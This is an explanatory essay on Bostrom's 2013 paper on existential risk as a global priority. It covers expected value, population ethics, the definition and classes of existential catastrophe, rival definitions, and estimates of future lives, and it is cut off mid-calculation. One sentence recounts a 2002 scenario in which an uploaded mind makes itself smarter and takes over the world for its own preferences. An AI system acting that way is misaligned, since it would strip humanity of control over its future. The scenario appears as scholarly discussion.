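# Bostrom's 2013 case for making existential risk reduction a global priority

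## The 2013 paper, its argument and its assumptions

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, a moral philosophy paper published in the journal Global Policy in February 2013, Nick Bostrom argues that people who want to benefit humanity as a whole should put reducing existential risk first. He defines an existential risk as one that threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely, or to permanently and drastically destroy its potential for desirable development. If such a risk comes true, it is an existential catastrophe. Extinction is the obvious example, but humanity surviving in a permanently stunted condition also counts. In the *Existential Risks FAQ* (2013), a plain-language companion to the paper, Bostrom compares that condition to a lifetime prison sentence or severe brain damage in an individual.

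Bostrom wrote the paper as a professor of philosophy at Oxford and director of its Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre that had worked on existential risks since 2006. The paper's central concept comes from his *Existential Risks* (2002), which also gave a first classification of the risks. The claim that utilitarians, who judge actions by the well-being they produce, should make lowering these risks their chief goal comes from his *Astronomical Waste* (2003).

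Bostrom shifted his emphasis from the concept of existential risk to its practical implications between two drafts in 2011. In the abstract of the first, *The concept of existential risk*, he set out to elaborate the concept, improve the classification and describe the challenges that the risks pose. He then rewrote the text substantially, as a December 2011 post on the forum site GreaterWrong noted, and retitled it *Existential risk prevention as the most important task for humanity*. The new abstract adds the claim that reducing existential risk, through a rule called maxipok, can serve utilitarians as a "strongly action-guiding principle". The Alignment Forum's *Existential risk* entry lists the article as forthcoming in Global Policy under almost the same title. The published title replaced "the most important task for humanity" with the milder "global priority", but the abstract remained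 almost unchanged.

Bostrom's paper appeared in Global Policy, whose editors want to reach senior policymakers, companies, non-governmental organizations and international bodies as well as academics, according to the journal's *Editorial Statement & Background*. Its research articles go through peer review. The journal's *Editorial Statement* (2014) lists the provision of global public goods among its topics, and Bostrom treats safety from existential catastrophe as such a good, because nobody can keep others from enjoying it and one person's enjoyment leaves no less for the rest. Markets tend to undersupply public goods because whoever pays for them captures only a small share of the benefit. The problem is worse than usual for existential safety because most of the beneficiaries do not exist yet, and even a world state would capture only the part that goes to people now alive. The paper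 begins with a list of policy implications for readers in government. These include that there is a moral case for ranking existential risk reduction above every other global public good, and that the most cost-effective way to start may be to fund research on the risks and possible countermeasures.

### Expected value and axiology

The moral case draws on a theory of how to choose under uncertainty and on a theory of what makes outcomes good.

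Bostrom's argument uses expected value, which is the sum of the values of an action's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a cyclist leaves a £400 bicycle outside a shop where thieves take one unlocked bicycle in twenty. Her expected loss is £20. A lock that cuts the chance of theft to one in a hundred reduces the expected loss to £4, so the lock is worth £16 to her on this trip, even though the bicycle would probably have been safe without it. More generally, if V is the value at stake and Δp is the amount by which a precaution lowers the probability of losing it, the precaution is worth Δp × V. In Bostrom's argument, V is the value of humanity's future.

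There are no statistics on existential catastrophe like those on theft. Bostrom holds that the relevant probability is epistemic, meaning roughly the confidence that an ideally reasonable observer would have on the evidence now available. He gives the example of a cave that may contain a hungry lion. Even if the cave is empty, it is unsafe in the sense that matters for deciding to someone outside who cannot tell, and it is rational to stay out if the expected harm of entering outweighs the expected benefit. Probabilities of this kind can change as evidence comes in. They can also rest heavily on judgement, which makes them easier to dispute than probabilities based on recorded events.

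The cyclist can read the value at stake off a price tag, but comparing whole futures requires an axiology, a theory of which outcomes are better than others. Bostrom allows that an adviser might properly use the preferences of a particular decision maker. He wants an ethically warranted assignment of value instead, because he is asking what society's priorities ought to be, not what they are.

Axiologies disagree about how to compare futures that differ in how many people live in them or in who those people are. For example, one world might have a billion people with good lives, and a second might have the same billion, exactly as well off, plus another billion whose lives are just as good. On the total view, an outcome is better the larger its sum of well-being, with future and additional lives counted equally, so the second world is better and contains twice as much value. On a person-affecting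 view, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people. The second world is then no better, because the original billion are equally well off in both worlds, and if the extra billion had never existed, they would not have been there to lose anything.

The total view and a person-affecting view differ enormously on how bad human extinction would be. The total view counts everyone who would have lived later as part of the loss. Bostrom explained in *Astronomical Waste* that, on a person-affecting view, extinction is bad only because it makes past or ongoing lives worse.

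The survey article *Population Ethics* describes other theories, including an average view, which ranks populations by their average well-being, and critical-level theories, which count only well-being above some positive baseline. In *Population axiology*, Hilary Greaves finds that every existing theory faces objections that are serious at least on their face. She also reports a series of impossibility theorems, which prove for various lists of conditions that no axiology can satisfy every condition on the list. The conditions all look compelling, so choosing any theory means giving up at least one intuition.

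### The simplifying assumptions

Bostrom stays out of this dispute. "I will not here attempt to adjudicate any foundational axiological disagreement," he writes, and he asks the reader instead to consider a simplified version of one important class of theories. It has four assumptions:

- The lives of persons usually have some significant positive value.
- Value adds up, so that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one.
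- A life of a given quality and length is worth the same whenever it takes place.
- Such a life is also worth the same whether the person already exists or will come into existence only as a result of later events and choices.

The assumptions about addition, dates and existence together amount to the total view. The argument depends equally on the assumption that lives usually have positive value, which is a separate claim about how lives actually go. Someone who held the total view but believed that most lives contain more misery than happiness would expect a long future to make things worse. In 2002, Bostrom mentioned Schopenhauer's opinion that it would be better not to exist and acknowledged that his own account of sudden extinction as a disaster implicitly assumed otherwise. In *Astronomical Waste* he called the assumption weak, meaning undemanding, because people commonly suppose that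 even present lives are worth living and a civilization advanced enough to settle other star systems could probably secure at least minimally good conditions. Such a civilization might not do so, however, and the 2013 paper has a category of existential catastrophe for civilizations that master technology and then use it badly.

The assumption that value adds up excludes the average view. If future generations are about as well off as earlier ones, another ten thousand years of them would leave the average about the same, so on the average view their absence would be no loss. Bostrom may not need strict addition, though. He argued in *Astronomical Waste* that a similar conclusion follows as long as some significant component of the good is sufficiently additive, even if another component, such as diversity, adds less and less value as the population grows.

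The assumption about dates excludes discounting, the routine practice in economics of giving a benefit less weight the later it arrives. At a constant rate of 1 per cent a year, a life a thousand years from now counts for about one twenty-thousandth of a life today, and an endless future with a steady population counts for about as much as a single century would without discounting. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that his conclusion could survive some degree of discounting. For a population of steady size, that is true only if the rate is very low or falls towards zero over time.

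The argument relies heavily on the assumption about existence, which excludes person-affecting views. Without it, the loss from a sudden extinction would be only what the people alive at the time would lose. That would still be a worse disaster than any in history, but other large causes could conceivably rival it, given the right odds and costs.

Bostrom does not argue for any of the four assumptions in the paper. He says they could be relaxed and complications introduced, but he keeps to the simplest case. In the FAQ he describes the moral assumptions behind the priority as "widely, though by no means universally, accepted", and adds that even people who have thought about the underlying questions at length have not reached a consensus. His conclusion that existential risk comes first is therefore conditional on value working roughly as he assumes. The paper's title omits this condition,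 but its closing part includes it, stating that reducing existential risk is a dominant priority in many aggregative consequentialist theories (those that judge actions by the summed value of their outcomes) and a very important concern in many others.

### The argument step by step

With the assumptions in place, the argument runs in five steps, each of which asks the reader for a judgement.

1. The future of humanity could hold an enormous amount of value. The reader must judge what would make a future desirable, and hence which outcomes besides extinction would forfeit it.
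2. An existential catastrophe would destroy most of that value. This requires an estimate of how much would have come about if the catastrophe had not happened.
3. The risk of such a catastrophe is not negligible, and people can reduce it. Here the question is how likely a catastrophe is, and how far a given effort would lower the probability.
4. Uncertain value should count in proportion to its probability. One has to decide whether this remains sound when the probability is minute and the value vast.
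5. Reducing existential risk should therefore dominate impersonal altruism. What remains to settle is whether a rule concerned only with avoiding existential catastrophe is a good guide to actual choices.

Because the argument multiplies probability by value, a very large value can make up for a very small probability. Bostrom relies on this openly, writing that perhaps the strongest reason for judging the total risk to be significant is the size of what is at stake. "Significant" must here mean worth acting on, since the size of a loss is no evidence that it will happen. Thinking existential catastrophe improbable is therefore not enough to reject the conclusion. A more damaging objection is that ordinary multiplication may not be appropriate at such extremes. Bostrom acknowledges in a note that there are unresolved problems with infinite values and extremely small probabilities, but says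 that he will not discuss them.

The claim that people can reduce the risk also needs separate support, because nobody has a reason to act against a catastrophe that nobody can make less likely, however much value it threatens. The paper's examples of ways to reduce the risk include defences against asteroids and reserves that would help people survive a range of disasters. In the FAQ, Bostrom concedes that very little is known about which actions would lower the risk, and at what cost, which is a large part of why he recommends research before most other measures.

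Bostrom limits his conclusion to cases where people act out of "an impersonal concern for humankind as a whole". In those cases, he says, reducing existential risk should be a dominant consideration. A parent who pays for a child's schooling, or a debtor who repays a friend, usually has some other motive, and the argument does not imply that either should stop. He grants that there are moral ends other than preventing existential catastrophe. In the FAQ he further limits the claim to methods that are "deontologically permissible", meaning that they break no moral prohibition that holds whatever the consequences, as many people think the prohibition on killing the innocent does. He also asks there whether it would be better to help people who exist now and need help. The easy answer, he says, is to do both, and perhaps that is correct.

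The claim is a strong one within impersonal altruism, however. Bostrom proposes a rule of thumb for it called maxipok, which is to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Because the rule sorts all possible futures by whether they contain such a catastrophe, its recommendations depend on what counts as one.

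## Deciding which outcomes count as existential catastrophes

Nearly every word of Bostrom's definition affects which outcomes count as existential catastrophes. The definition covers the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and the permanent, drastic loss of its potential for desirable development.

### The terms of the definition

Extinction is "premature" if it comes before technological maturity, which Bostrom defines as having capabilities that give economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. He needs the word "premature" because humanity will certainly die out at some point, if only when the universe runs out of usable energy, as Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023). If humanity's descendants last until physical limits of that kind stop them, and by then have realized a reasonably large part of their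 potential, Bostrom calls the outcome an existential success.

Bostrom uses "humanity" as shorthand for Earth-originating intelligent life, where "intelligent" means capable of developing language, science, technology and cumulative culture. He gives the biological species Homo sapiens no special status. People's descendants might evolve, or alter themselves, until they could no longer interbreed with present-day humans. Bostrom thinks this need not be a catastrophe and might be very desirable. He adds that permanently losing the possibility of such a transformation might itself be an existential catastrophe.

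The phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life" is a little too broad for Bostrom's purpose. Earth may stay habitable for another billion years or so, and if humans died out, another intelligent species might evolve here. The phrase would cover that species too, but Bostrom counts the premature extinction of humanity as a catastrophe whether or not a replacement appears. He argues that a replacement is far from certain, especially if the great apes die out too, and that it might lack the qualities that people have reason to value. *Are existential risks just about humanity*, a Convergence Analysis commentary on the various definitions, avoids the ambiguity by referring to humanity or its "descendants".

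"Permanent" excludes disasters from which humanity recovers. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom gave the example of a Nazi-style Reich that lasts a decade. It would be extremely horrible, and the persecuted groups might never recover, but humanity as a whole eventually could.

"Drastic" excludes small losses, even permanent ones. Bostrom measures losses against what humanity could have achieved, so a future could be better than the present and still count as a drastic loss.

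Calling a future "desirable" is a value judgement, and it can change which outcomes count as existential catastrophes. Bostrom observed in 2002 that many people want very much not to die, so one might think that a good future is largely one that the people now alive get to enjoy. On that view, even a smooth transition to a wonderful future in eighty years would be a major existential risk, because nearly all of them would be dead by then. He left the question open. In the 2013 paper, he assumes that a life has the same value whenever it takes place, which rules out that view, and he describes even a delay of several million years as "brief".

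The definition does not require an existential catastrophe to be bad all things considered. One catastrophe might prevent a worse one, and some theories of value might rate certain kinds of extinction as relatively benign. Bostrom expects that most existential catastrophes would be bad, but he treats this as a separate claim that needs its own support.

### Scope and severity

Bostrom uses a grid to show how existential risks relate to other risks. One axis is scope, or how many people a disaster would affect: one person, a region or group, most or all people in the world, numerous generations ("trans-generational"), or all or almost all future generations ("pan-generational"). The other axis is severity. A harm may be imperceptible, endurable, or "crushing", meaning it causes death or a permanent and drastic reduction in quality of life. Existential risks are those that are at least pan-generational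 and at least crushing.

A risk can meet either condition without the other. The loss of the last copy of a minor poem would affect every later generation, but hardly anyone would notice. A plague that killed half the people now alive would be crushing, but if the survivors rebuilt, their descendants a thousand years later might be no worse off.

Bostrom's 2002 grid had six boxes. Five held examples of lesser risks, namely a stolen car, a fatal car crash, a recession in one country, a genocide and the thinning of the ozone layer. The sixth, for risks both "global" and "terminal", was for existential risks. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* (Torres, 2015) reproduces a 2008 version in which the widest scope is "transgenerational", which then meant all the generations that could ever exist. By 2013 Bostrom had separated disasters that affect many generations from those that affect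 practically all of them. The change suits his argument, in which nearly all of the loss falls on the future. He also mentions two possible extensions of the grid without exploring them. A disaster of "cosmic" scope would leave the whole reachable part of the universe unable to produce intelligent life, and one of "hellish" severity would leave people in a state much worse than death.

*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory*, criticises the 2002 grid for setting the bar for existential risk "incredibly and unnecessarily high", so that historical violence on a planetary scale falls into a lesser category. The chapter is right about the classification, but Bostrom had said that calling a risk endurable does not make it acceptable or unserious. He was distinguishing between disasters that humanity can recover and learn from and those that it cannot.

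A less obvious difficulty with the grid is Bostrom's claim that existential catastrophes without extinction also involve pan-generational crushing. This is easier to accept for a world of starving survivors than for a comfortable society that had stopped inventing things, where people would live no worse than their ancestors. They would be badly off only compared with what might have been, and much of the loss would consist of happy people who never came to exist. Anyone who calls this "crushing" must already accept that a life never lived, or never improved, is a loss of the same general kind as a death.

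### The four classes

Most discussion of existential risk before 2013 dealt only with extinction, according to Bostrom. His classification adds three other ways for humanity to fail. One can sort any imagined future by asking four questions in order:

1. Does humanity die out before it reaches technological maturity? If so, the catastrophe is human extinction.
2. If humanity survives, does it ever reach technological maturity? If it never does, the catastrophe is permanent stagnation.
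3. If it does reach maturity, is the way in which it does so dismally and irremediably flawed? If so, the catastrophe is flawed realization.
4. If it starts out well, do later developments permanently ruin its prospects? If so, the catastrophe is subsequent ruination. If not, there has been no existential catastrophe.

Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe because a civilization that never reaches technological maturity loses all the good it could have done with mature technology. He expects that a mature civilization could settle space on a large scale with self-replicating probes, modify human biology, and build computers powerful enough to run emulations of human brains and wholly artificial minds. It would get more value out of each unit of matter and energy, and would have far more of both.

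Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of stagnation. In an unrecovered collapse, humanity permanently loses much of its present economic and technological capability. Since one would expect survivors to rebuild eventually, even after a worldwide nuclear war, this scenario needs some explanation of why they do not. Perhaps the disaster has destroyed a resource that recovery depends on, or the human gene pool has degenerated. Or perhaps somebody has discovered a way for tiny groups to bring down civilization, and nobody can erase the knowledge. In plateauing, progress levels off, perhaps somewhat above the present level but far below technological maturity. For example, a stable world regime might block further change and use ubiquitous surveillance and mind-altering drugs to make its own overthrow impossible.

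Recurrent collapse is a cycle of collapse and recovery that continues for a very long time and ends in extinction. Bostrom finds it hard to explain how this could happen. The cause would have to be strong enough to bring down civilization everywhere but too weak to kill everyone, and it would have to strike each time people rebuilt, whatever they had learned from the last collapse. The more cycles there are, the more likely it is that one will break the pattern and lead to maturity, to a collapse without recovery, or to extinction. He applies the same reasoning to plateaus, which become less likely the longer they are supposed to last.

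A flawed realization is "dismal" if it allows only a small part of the value humanity could otherwise have realized, and "irremediable" if nobody can feasibly fix it later. In the unconsummated kind, humanity develops mature technology but never puts it to good use. Bostrom's main example is a future in which machine intelligence replaces biological intelligence but the machines have no conscious experience. Such a civilization might be very wealthy and capable, but arguably nobody would exist to enjoy the wealth. In other versions, minds are far less happy than they could have been, or vast numbers of very happy minds live in a world that lacks some other crucial ingredient of a good future.

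In the ephemeral kind, humanity at first uses its technology well, but the arrangement is bound to degenerate. Humanity might reach technological maturity with divisions that inevitably split it into competing factions, after which nobody can restore unity. The factions might then waste their resources on wars, or on a race to settle space won by whoever spends least on anything except expansion.

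In subsequent ruination, by contrast, the initial arrangement is sound but is later ruined. Bostrom thinks this may be unlikely, for reasons that bear on the size of the overall risk. He suggests that the main source of such ruin might be hostile extraterrestrials or, if the known world is a simulation, the people running it. He includes the class mostly for completeness, because people today can address it only by reaching technological maturity in good condition.

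The following table applies the four questions to six cases.

| Case | Verdict | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| A war kills 99 per cent of people; the survivors rebuild and their descendants flourish with mature technology | No existential catastrophe | Humanity recovers |
| An engineered virus kills everyone this century | Human extinction | Nobody is left to reach maturity |
| A stable world regime blocks new technology for good | Permanent stagnation (plateauing) | Humanity survives but never matures |
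| Unconscious machines replace people and run a rich civilization | Flawed realization (unconsummated) | The technology is mature but almost nothing of value comes of it |
| Hostile extraterrestrials destroy a flourishing mature civilization | Subsequent ruination | The original arrangement was good |
| A mature civilization realizes most of its potential and dies out as the universe runs down | No existential catastrophe | Extinction comes after success |

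The war would kill more people than any event in history, but whether Bostrom classifies it as an existential catastrophe depends on what the survivors' descendants eventually do. If they never rebuilt, the war would have caused an unrecovered collapse.

A regime that permanently blocked technology is hard to classify. No civilization confined to Earth can outlast the planet, so this regime, like every other case of permanent stagnation, would end in extinction before humanity reached maturity. Read literally, the class of human extinction would then include every case of permanent stagnation. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, describe a similar case, in which a totalitarian regime takes over the world and uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion. Thousands of years later, a supervolcano makes farming impossible for decades, and everyone dies.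 They conclude that the takeover did the worst of the damage, since after it something was bound to wipe out humanity eventually. One can separate the two classes in the same way, by asking which event destroyed humanity's potential instead of which event killed the last person.

### How the classes changed after 2002

Bostrom's first classification also had four classes, with names inspired by T. S. Eliot's lines about the world ending with a whimper instead of a bang. A bang is extinction in a relatively sudden accidental or deliberate disaster. In a crunch, human life continues, but humanity permanently loses the chance to develop into "posthumanity", a society of technologically enhanced beings with much greater abilities and much longer lives. In a shriek, humanity attains some form of posthumanity, but only an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable. In a whimper, a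 posthuman civilization arises but slowly and irrevocably evolves until the things people value have vanished or survive only to a minuscule degree.

Crunches correspond closely to permanent stagnation, and shrieks to unconsummated realization. In one shriek scenario, an "upload", a human mind transferred to a computer, keeps making itself smarter until it can take over the world and arrange it to suit its selfish preferences.

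Bangs do not match the 2013 category of human extinction exactly. If ordinary humans died out through a gradual loss of fertility, for instance, this would be too slow for a bang, and it could not be a crunch because human life would not continue. Under the 2013 classification, it is human extinction. A sudden disaster that wiped out an advanced posthuman civilization would be a bang, but under the 2013 classification it would usually be subsequent ruination.

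Bostrom divided the whimpers between two of the new classes. His two main examples in 2002 were the erosion of human values by evolutionary competition and a slow conquest by extraterrestrials. In the later scheme, the competition leads to ephemeral realization, because the civilization matures without the coordination needed to stop the competition. The conquest belongs to subsequent ruination, because the threat comes from outside a civilization that is soundly arranged. The new scheme classifies catastrophes by how far humanity had got when things went wrong, and no longer partly by how fast the end came. This makes it easier to check that the classes leave no gaps.

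The largest change was replacing posthumanity with technological maturity, which shifted the criterion from what kind of beings exist to what they can do. Bostrom explains in a note that a mature civilization need not use all of its technologies, or even have built them, as long as it could develop and deploy them quickly and easily. A society of unenhanced people with such powers would have been hard to classify under the 2002 scheme, since it was not posthuman but nothing had stopped it from becoming so. Under the later scheme it is technologically mature, and the remaining question is whether it lives well.

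The new term also makes the standard relative to what is feasible. One of the "crunches" in Bostrom's 2002 paper was "technological arrest", in which the transition to a posthuman world proves so difficult that humanity never manages it. If the transition was never possible, the feasible maximum is lower than people had hoped, and a civilization that gets close to that maximum has not stagnated.

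The change let Bostrom define the second class without deciding what is good, which is probably its main attraction. The paper still includes the idea of enhancement, as his remark about losing the possibility of transforming human nature shows.

### Facts, values and the missing threshold

Bostrom describes human extinction and permanent stagnation as purely descriptive classes, and flawed realization and subsequent ruination as normative ones. Without knowing what makes a life good, an observer with enough information could tell whether humanity had died out or stopped short of mature technology, but whether a mature civilization is dismally flawed depends on what is worth having.

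Bostrom does not think the concept of existential catastrophe is defective for being partly evaluative, since "democracy" is too. A jar of sterile pebbles is clearly not a democracy, but some real political systems cannot be classified without deciding what a democracy ought to be. Some cases of flawed realization are also clear. He thinks nearly everyone would agree that it would be one if a small population led miserable lives in a wrecked ecosystem while great technological powers lay unused. Other cases depend on contested views. If relieving the suffering of wild animals is important, for example, a mature civilization that never did so might count as a failure, however well its own members lived. How to act when unsure which view is right is part of the larger problem of moral uncertainty.

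The descriptive classes avoid such disputes, but they may not match the general definition. That definition concerns potential for *desirable* development, whereas a civilization counts as permanently stagnant if it never reaches technological maturity. The two tests agree only if mature technology would have made the future much better. Bostrom thinks it plausibly would, and he calls the loss of the opportunity "prima facie enormous", meaning enormous unless there is some reason to think otherwise. Someone who expected mature technology to bring mostly misery would accept that the civilization had stagnated but deny that it had lost anything desirable.

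Bostrom also leaves unclear how much loss is "drastic". He says that a flawed realization achieves "but a small part" of the available value and an existential success "a reasonably large part", but he gives no figure for either. A future that realized a third of its potential might fall between them. For most purposes the vagueness does little harm, because extinction is plainly different from a flourishing civilization. It matters more in choices between futures near the boundary, where a small difference in value can decide whether a future counts as OK. Greaves defends some vagueness on the grounds that a vague concept should have a vague definition. She suggests that the threshold might be a loss of 90 per cent of the value at stake, or 50 per cent.

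### The techno-utopian objection

Bostrom classes any outcome in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity as permanent stagnation, which he counts as an existential catastrophe along with a nuclear war that kills everyone. The class would include the future of a peaceful civilization that decided to do without advanced technology, even if it shared its wealth fairly, looked after its environment and lasted for a billion years.

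Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, make almost exactly this case against Bostrom. Carla Zoe Cremer then worked at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, and Luke Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. They argue that the field grew out of a "techno-utopian approach" with three parts. The first is transhumanism, the view that exploring enhanced or posthuman forms of life is valuable. The second is total utilitarianism, the view that people should maximize the sum of well-being. The third is strong longtermism, which they describe as the view that people may sometimes be morally required to choose whatever they expect to be best for the long-run future. In their view, Bostrom builds these ideals into the definition of existential risk, so that anything short of fully exploiting the available matter is a failure.

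Cremer and Kemp then argue that most people do not share these ideals. In one survey they cite, fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the wider family of theories to which utilitarianism belongs. In another, a 2007 survey of World Transhumanist Association members, about 90 per cent of the 760 respondents were men, and the median age was in the early thirties. The second survey is thin evidence about the general public because it shows who joins a transhumanist organization, not how many other people would accept some of its ideas. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that nobody knows that number. They also accept that an unpopular view may be correct, but they object that a field that claims to speak for all of humanity takes a risk if it relies on one uncommon view when moral and factual questions are so uncertain.

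One of several replies that Bostrom's paper supports is that technological maturity requires the ability to do things, not the decision to do them. A civilization that had mature technology within easy reach and chose to live simply would not have stagnated. This weakens but does not remove the claim that anything but full exploitation is a failure. A mature civilization must still avoid flawed realization, and to that end Bostrom recommends a course on which humanity will eventually gather most of the attainable cosmic resources and put them to "near-optimal use". If simple living realized only a small part of the possible value, it would be a dismal flaw by his standard, even if everyone had chosen it freely.

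A second reply is that outcomes in the same category need not be equally bad. Bostrom says that the classes without extinction are "of comparable seriousness" and may involve similarly enormous losses, but he does not say that every example is equally bad. On the total view, a billion years of good lives would be far better than extinction this century. But both outcomes might fall so far short of what a civilization spread across many galaxies could achieve that the difference between them would look small in comparison. Cremer and Kemp overstate the point when they write of moral equivalence, but they are right that the definition counts both outcomes as existential catastrophes.

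Bostrom might also question whether the peaceful civilization is possible. He doubts that a civilization could stay on a plateau for so long, and he argues that humanity should look for a sustainable course of development instead of a sustainable resting place. He compares humanity's position to that of a rocket in mid-air. The rocket can hover for a while by burning just enough fuel, but it crashes when the fuel runs out, so it does better to burn fuel faster and escape Earth's gravity. The analogy gives some reason to doubt that a society without advanced technology would be safe, but it doesn't answer Cremer and Kemp's case. They stipulate that the civilization lasts for a billion years, so the question is whether such a future would be a catastrophe.

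The most promising reply is that a civilization that can still change course can decide later that a simple life is best, while one that has lost that ability cannot choose anything else.

Bostrom argues that people may be badly confused about value and should therefore preserve their ability to recognize it and act on it. Transhumanists and their critics could both accept this. It is a reason to avoid closing off options, but it doesn't show that a future is catastrophic if people keep their options open and never use them.

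In the 2024 reprint of *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp propose separating the study of extinction and global catastrophe from two ethical questions, what would be good or bad about extinction and about different forms of society. Researchers with different values could then study the same dangers. The proposal works well for extinction and for disasters that can be measured in deaths. It is harder to apply to a permanent tyranny, which belongs on a list of the worst outcomes only because of a judgement about how people ought to live. Greaves notes that no existing definition of existential catastrophe is purely descriptive, except those in terms of extinction alone.

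### Rival definitions

Another weakness of Bostrom's definition, which other philosophers have tried to repair, is that it has no clear place for chances of recovery. Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and leaves humanity only a slight chance of escaping. Excluding this takeover from existential catastrophes would leave out the kind of event that people should try to avoid, but if it is included and humanity later escapes, the loss was not permanent. They conclude that potential is a matter of degree, and they define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Under this definition, the takeover counts as soon as it happens, even if humanity later escapes. The escape would be an "existential eucatastrophe", an event that greatly increases expected value, and the origin of life may have been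 an earlier example.

Ord (2020) returned to the idea of potential in *The precipice*, defining an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He sorts catastrophes by the kind of world they lock in: a world without humans, a world without civilization, or an "unrecoverable dystopia" in which civilization survives in a terrible form. None of these categories mentions technological maturity, so a reader can use them without first deciding how much technology a good future needs. However, the reader still faces that question when asking what humanity's potential is.

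Greaves considers three definitions of "potential". It might be the value of the best future that is still possible, but then a takeover with a 1 per cent chance of escape destroys hardly any potential, because the best future remains possible. It might be the expected value of the future if humanity acts as well as it can from now on. That definition excludes many of the cases that worry people, such as a lasting dictatorship, which is a catastrophe because humanity will not act as well as it can. Or it might be the expected value of the future, the definition she prefers, in which case she sees no need for a separate word.

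Her own definition counts an event as an existential catastrophe if it permanently removes a large share of the future's expected value. Leaving permanence aside, an event C qualifies if

E(now) − E(if C happened) > α × [E(now) − E(if humanity went extinct at once)].

Here E is the expected value of the future and α is the fraction that counts as large. The bracket on the right is the value of humanity's survival relative to immediate, painless extinction. Suppose that extinction scores 0 and humanity's present prospects score 100. A dictatorship then takes over. Its rule would be worth 2 if it lasted, but there is a 1 per cent chance of an escape that restores the full 100. Expected value falls to 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 100, or about 3, so the takeover destroys 97 per cent of the value at stake and is a catastrophe on any reasonable threshold. If potential meant the best future still possible,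 the takeover would not be a catastrophe, because a future worth 100 would still be possible. If catastrophes were defined by the value actually lost, nobody could be sure whether the takeover was one until the regime had either fallen or outlasted humanity.

Greaves interprets "if C happened" as asking what C would cause, not what one would learn from it. Her example is a dictatorship that is already unbeatable, although only its inner circle knows this. When everyone else finds out, a reasonable person's estimate of the future would fall drastically, but the discovery would not make the future any worse. On her reading, the takeover is therefore the catastrophe, and the discovery is only evidence of it. She uses the probabilities that the available evidence supports. Cotton-Barratt and Ord have objective probabilities in mind, which Greaves finds harder to specify, because if the laws of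 physics are deterministic, the actual future had a probability of 1 all along.

Because Greaves requires permanence, she also disagrees with Cotton-Barratt and Ord about another case. A powerful sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century, who all live in unrelieved torment, and after 2200 everything returns to normal. The loss of expected value could be as large as the loss from extinction, so this is an existential catastrophe on Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition. Greaves would exclude it because it does not reduce value throughout the future. She admits that the case is unrealistic, but prefers a narrower definition because it directs attention to the dangers that people actually face.

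None of these definitions settles the dispute over the peaceful civilization, but on an expected-value definition, the answer depends on how much more a technologically mature future would be worth than a simple and peaceful life on Earth. Suppose that humanity has an even chance of a technologically mature future worth 100 and of an early extinction worth 0, so that its prospects are worth 50. It then settles permanently into the simple and peaceful life. If that life is worth 30, humanity has lost two-fifths of its expected value, which is not a catastrophe if the threshold is half. If it is worth 1, humanity has lost nearly all of its expected value, which is a catastrophe. Bostrom's classification counts both cases as permanent stagnation.

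## Estimating how much value a catastrophe would destroy

Calculating the expected value of preventing a catastrophe requires an estimate of what humanity would lose. Bostrom introduces his estimate with a comparison from near the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), by the moral philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people see the biggest difference between peace and the 99 per cent war, but he believed the difference between the two wars was very much greater.

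A count of deaths supports the majority view. In a world of seven billion people, the 99 per cent war would kill 6.93 billion, and killing everyone would add only 70 million. But Parfit was thinking of the time that remains. Earth will be habitable for at least another billion years, and civilization began only a few thousand years ago. If all of that possible history were a day, he wrote, what has happened so far would be a fraction of a second. Five thousand years out of a billion would be about 0.4 seconds of that day.

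The comparison depends on whether the survivors of the 99 per cent war could rebuild. If they had a nine in ten chance, the war would destroy a tenth of the future's expected value and killing the survivors would destroy the other nine-tenths, so Parfit would still be right that the second loss is greater. If they had hardly any chance, most of the loss would come from the 99 per cent war itself, as most people suppose, though for a different reason.

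Bostrom also uses a graph of world population over the past century to show that picturing something slightly worse than the worst events in recent history is a poor way to imagine an existential catastrophe. The two world wars, the Spanish flu and the Holocaust scarcely show on the graph, at most as a brief slowing of growth. An existential catastrophe would show as a steep drop, but Bostrom argues that it would be terrible mainly because of the people who would otherwise have lived afterward. He therefore measures the loss by asking how much value would have come about without the catastrophe.

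### A billion people for a billion years

The smallest of Bostrom's three main estimates covers only biological human beings living on Earth. He follows Parfit in supposing that Earth will remain habitable for a billion years, and assumes that it could sustain at least a billion people. That makes 10⁹ × 10⁹ = 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ (ten quadrillion) lives of about a century each. He adds that these lives could be considerably better than the average life today, which disease, poverty and injustice often spoil.

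The population figure is modest. Published estimates of how many people Earth can support go as low as two billion, but almost all are above four billion, according to Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, a report from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. The duration is much more generous, since a typical mammalian species lasts between one and ten million years, and a billion years is at least a hundred times that. Humans may well be able to protect themselves in ways that other mammals cannot, but the estimate assumes that they survive for as long as the planet is habitable.

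### People across the reachable universe

Bostrom thinks the relevant number is how many descendants humanity could have in total, not just on Earth. He gives a lower bound of 10³⁴ years of life for biological humans throughout the part of the universe they could reach. A note lists the inputs but leaves out the working, so the following steps are a reconstruction from those inputs.

1. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, there is a limit to how far anyone setting out from Earth could ever get. Bostrom puts it at 4.74 gigaparsecs, or about 15 billion light years, measured by where galaxies are now. A sphere of that radius has a volume of about 1.3 × 10⁷⁹ cubic metres.
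2. He takes the density of ordinary matter to be 4.55 × 10⁻²⁸ kilograms per cubic metre. The sphere then contains about 6 × 10⁵¹ kilograms, which is 3 × 10²¹ times the mass of the Sun.
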